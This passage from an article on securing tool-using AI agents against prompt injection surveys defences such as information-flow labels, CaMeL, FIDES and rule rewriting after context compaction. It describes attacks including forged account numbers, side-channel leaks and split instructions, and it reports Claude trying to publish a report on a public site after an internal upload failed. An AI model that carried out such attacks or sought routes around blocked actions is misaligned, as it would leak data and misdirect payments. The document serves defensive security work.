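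Some permitted actions are harmful only because of the data involved, and labels help with these. In one of Zhou and colleagues' scenarios, a shopping assistant emails a customer's order history to an outside seller. The assistant needs to read orders and email sellers, so permissions on each tool would allow both steps. A confidentiality label on the orders would block the email.

Agents also exceed their instructions without an attacker. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside their permissions and still did more than anyone had asked. Agents look for another route after a refusal, too. In one incident that Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. In the sales assistant, a rule that blocks contracts as attachments would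 achieve little if the worker could copy the text into the body of the email, so the rule has to apply to the contract text in every tool that could carry it.

### Text that misleads the reader

An injection can do harm without causing any tool call. Someone sending an enquiry could make the quarantined model write in its summary that the finance team has already approved the customer for credit. The salesperson reads this and grants the credit terms by hand, using rights that the design withheld from the model.

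CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such harm from their system's goals, and Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more text that agents produce. Strangers could lie in emails even before language models existed. But the salesperson reads an email as a stranger's claim, whereas a summary appears in the company's own software, in a neutral tone, next to facts from the company's records.

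The interface can restore some of that difference. Code can show facts such as credit status directly from the finance system, in an area the model can't write to. The labels already identify which passages depend on outsiders' text, so the interface can set those apart and link them to the original message. A salesperson who opens the original will usually notice that the claim came from the enquirer, but most won't open it because they asked for a summary to avoid reading the message. For a large order, the company can require staff to check the finance record before they extend credit.

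### Leaks through what the agent does

An agent can reveal a secret without sending any of it. Suppose it schedules a customer's renewal call for this week if the contract is about to expire, and for next month otherwise. The invitation contains nothing confidential, but anyone who knows this rule can work out roughly when the contract ends. Security engineers call this an implicit flow, or more broadly a *side channel*.

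FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through an agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*, which concerns the effect *g* of one particular sequence of steps. If two sets of company data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, differ only in their secrets, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must look the same to an outsider. So the steps themselves can't copy a secret into public view. But the property doesn't cover the agent's choice of those steps, which may depend on the secret.

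A stronger property, *non-interference*, would close this gap by making everything an outsider can observe independent of the secrets. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid the agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading private data. For example, the sales assistant could no longer answer a customer after opening that customer's account.

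CaMeL has the same weakness. Its developers conclude that it "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks", as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. They demonstrated two side channels in it, one through indirect dependence on a private value and one through errors that an attacker can provoke. They also discuss timing leaks, which their implementation reduces.

Nobody can remove these leaks from a useful agent, so it makes sense to measure them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points to older research on how much information a system reveals, rather than whether it reveals any. If an outsider can distinguish *n* possible reactions, one observation reveals at most log₂ *n* bits. A single yes or no reveals at most 1 bit, which is usually harmless. But 20 answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a price between €0.01 and €10,000 to the cent, because there are a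 million possible prices and 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million.

Limiting how many answers each outsider can get is therefore more useful than trying to make every answer reveal nothing. The company can also send the same acknowledgement whether or not a lookup failed, and reply at fixed times. An attacker with many email addresses can get around a per-address limit, so the assistant also needs a limit on how many replies may draw on any one contract.

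### Text that outlives its label

Saved text can delay an injection's effect. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. On Tuesday the user says, "Pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." If an attacker changed the account number on the invoice and the saved note lost its label, the agent treats the number as company data on Tuesday.

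SPA stores each result with its label. The model that plans later work sees only a description of the result, and the value is supplied with its original label when the plan runs. On a version of AgentDojo with several requests per session, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. The agent still found and reused a saved result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available, so labelled memory can work well. But the integrity rules again blocked much legitimate work, and the share of completed tasks fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

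Labels can also disappear within a session. When a long conversation approaches the limit of what the model can process, the application *compacts* it by having a model summarise the earlier part, and the agent continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and in all of them the application inserted the summary as a message from the user.

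That placement undermines any defence that derives its rules from the user's request, as Progent does, because the model that writes the rules may be reading an attacker's words attributed to the user. Progent's own software avoids some of this risk by writing the rules once per session, but the agent then often fails at later requests. In 60 test sessions, it completed the second task in 7 with the original rules and in 41 with rules rewritten for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore studied Progent with rules rewritten for each request.

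1. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which an attacker wrote, states a different account number. It contains no instruction.
3. The application compacts the session, and the summary includes both numbers.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

When GPT-4o wrote the rules from the summary, they allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). The figure was 59% for the newer GPT-5.5, and zero when either model wrote the rules from the user's own messages. Under the rules from the summary, an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

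A better summariser wouldn't fix this. Recent models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that repeated the attacker's account details, but they rarely flagged an account number written as plain data. Fei and colleagues prove why. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the chance that a system allows a payment to the account in a genuine notice, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the chance that it allows one to the account in a forged notice. If the system has only the text to go on, then

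*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV

where TV is the total variation distance between what the system reads in the two cases, the same measure that Pant and colleagues used for instructions and data. A good forgery brings TV close to 0, and the system then has to accept forged notices about as often as genuine ones.

The fix is to have the rule-writing model read only the user's original messages, while the agent can still read the summary. The application attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and carries the message unchanged through every compaction. It also checks that the list of messages is complete and in order, so an attacker can't replay an old request or drop a cancellation. If a check fails, the agent can't call any tools. This adds less than half a millisecond per request.

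Fei and colleagues tested it in 40 attacked sessions. When they used it and marked the summary as tool output, successful attacks fell from seven to none, and the number of users' tasks the agent completed rose from nine to 19. OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex's reviewing model on 15 October 2026 and now attributes summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues' own version of such a filter worked in tests within one running program, but it let forged records through when an agent could edit the file that stored the session.

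The tagged messages don't help if the user says "pay the account in the notice", because whoever wrote the notice then chooses the account. The tags also mark pasted text as the user's own. The sales assistant can avoid most of the problem by handling each enquiry in a session too short to need compaction, and by keeping the developers' rules in code that no summary can change.

### Safe parts that leak together

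Handing work to another agent can change the apparent author of a text in the same way. In Claude Code, for example, the main agent's instructions reach a sub-agent as a message from the user. Fei and colleagues' proof covers this case, but they haven't yet measured how often it happens. They also cite attacks that split an instruction into several harmless-looking fragments. The fragments combine only when a model compresses them, so a filter that checks each one on arrival would find nothing wrong.

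Two agents can also leak data that neither could leak alone. Suppose one agent at the sales company reads contracts and writes reports to an internal folder, but cannot send data outside the company. A second agent, which has no access to contracts, turns the folder's contents into a weekly post in the chat channel shared with the partner firm. Each would pass a review by itself, but together they carry contract terms to the partner. Labels stored with the files, as in Flowsh, would stop this if both agents used the same labels, but agents built by different teams may well not.

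Labels help less when each agent has permission to release its own figure. Suppose one agent may tell a partner the average price that five customers pay, and another may give the average for all but the newest of them. If the averages are €100 and €95, the partner can work out that the newest customer pays 5 × €100 − 4 × €95 = €120. To prevent this, somebody has to track everything the company's agents have told the same outsider, which is much harder than approving each figure.

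### What engineering can fix

| Weakness | What better engineering can do | What the task leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Treat unlabelled tools and free-text fields as untrusted | An employee retypes a stranger's words |
| Decisions based on outsiders' text | Offer a short list of acceptable choices | The company wants strangers to influence the result |
| Label spread | Use fresh contexts and plan around the policies | Some tasks need a stranger's text and private data together |
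| Approval fatigue | Ask rarely, and show the effect and the source | People have limited attention |
| Permitted actions and misleading text | Take amounts and facts from company records | Free text can contain promises or lies |
| Side channels | Limit how many answers an outsider can get | Useful actions depend on private data |
| Memory, compaction and several agents | Keep labels and the user's own words with the data | The user leaves a decision to a document |

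Most of the labelling and memory problems are ordinary defects. Vendors can stop agents from trusting unlabelled content or presenting summaries under the user's name without making the agents less useful. These repairs should come first, because a check that relies on a false label does not provide protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that limiting an agent's authority without tracking what influenced the agent deals with "only part of the cause".

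The problems in the right-hand column would remain even in a system with no bugs. A company that invites enquiries wants strangers to affect what its assistant does, and a reply based on a customer's account will reveal something about that account. The company therefore has to decide for each task how much it would lose if the stranger were lying. The assistant can accept a proposed meeting time because the loss would be small, but an employee should confirm a change of bank details by calling the supplier on a number the company already has.
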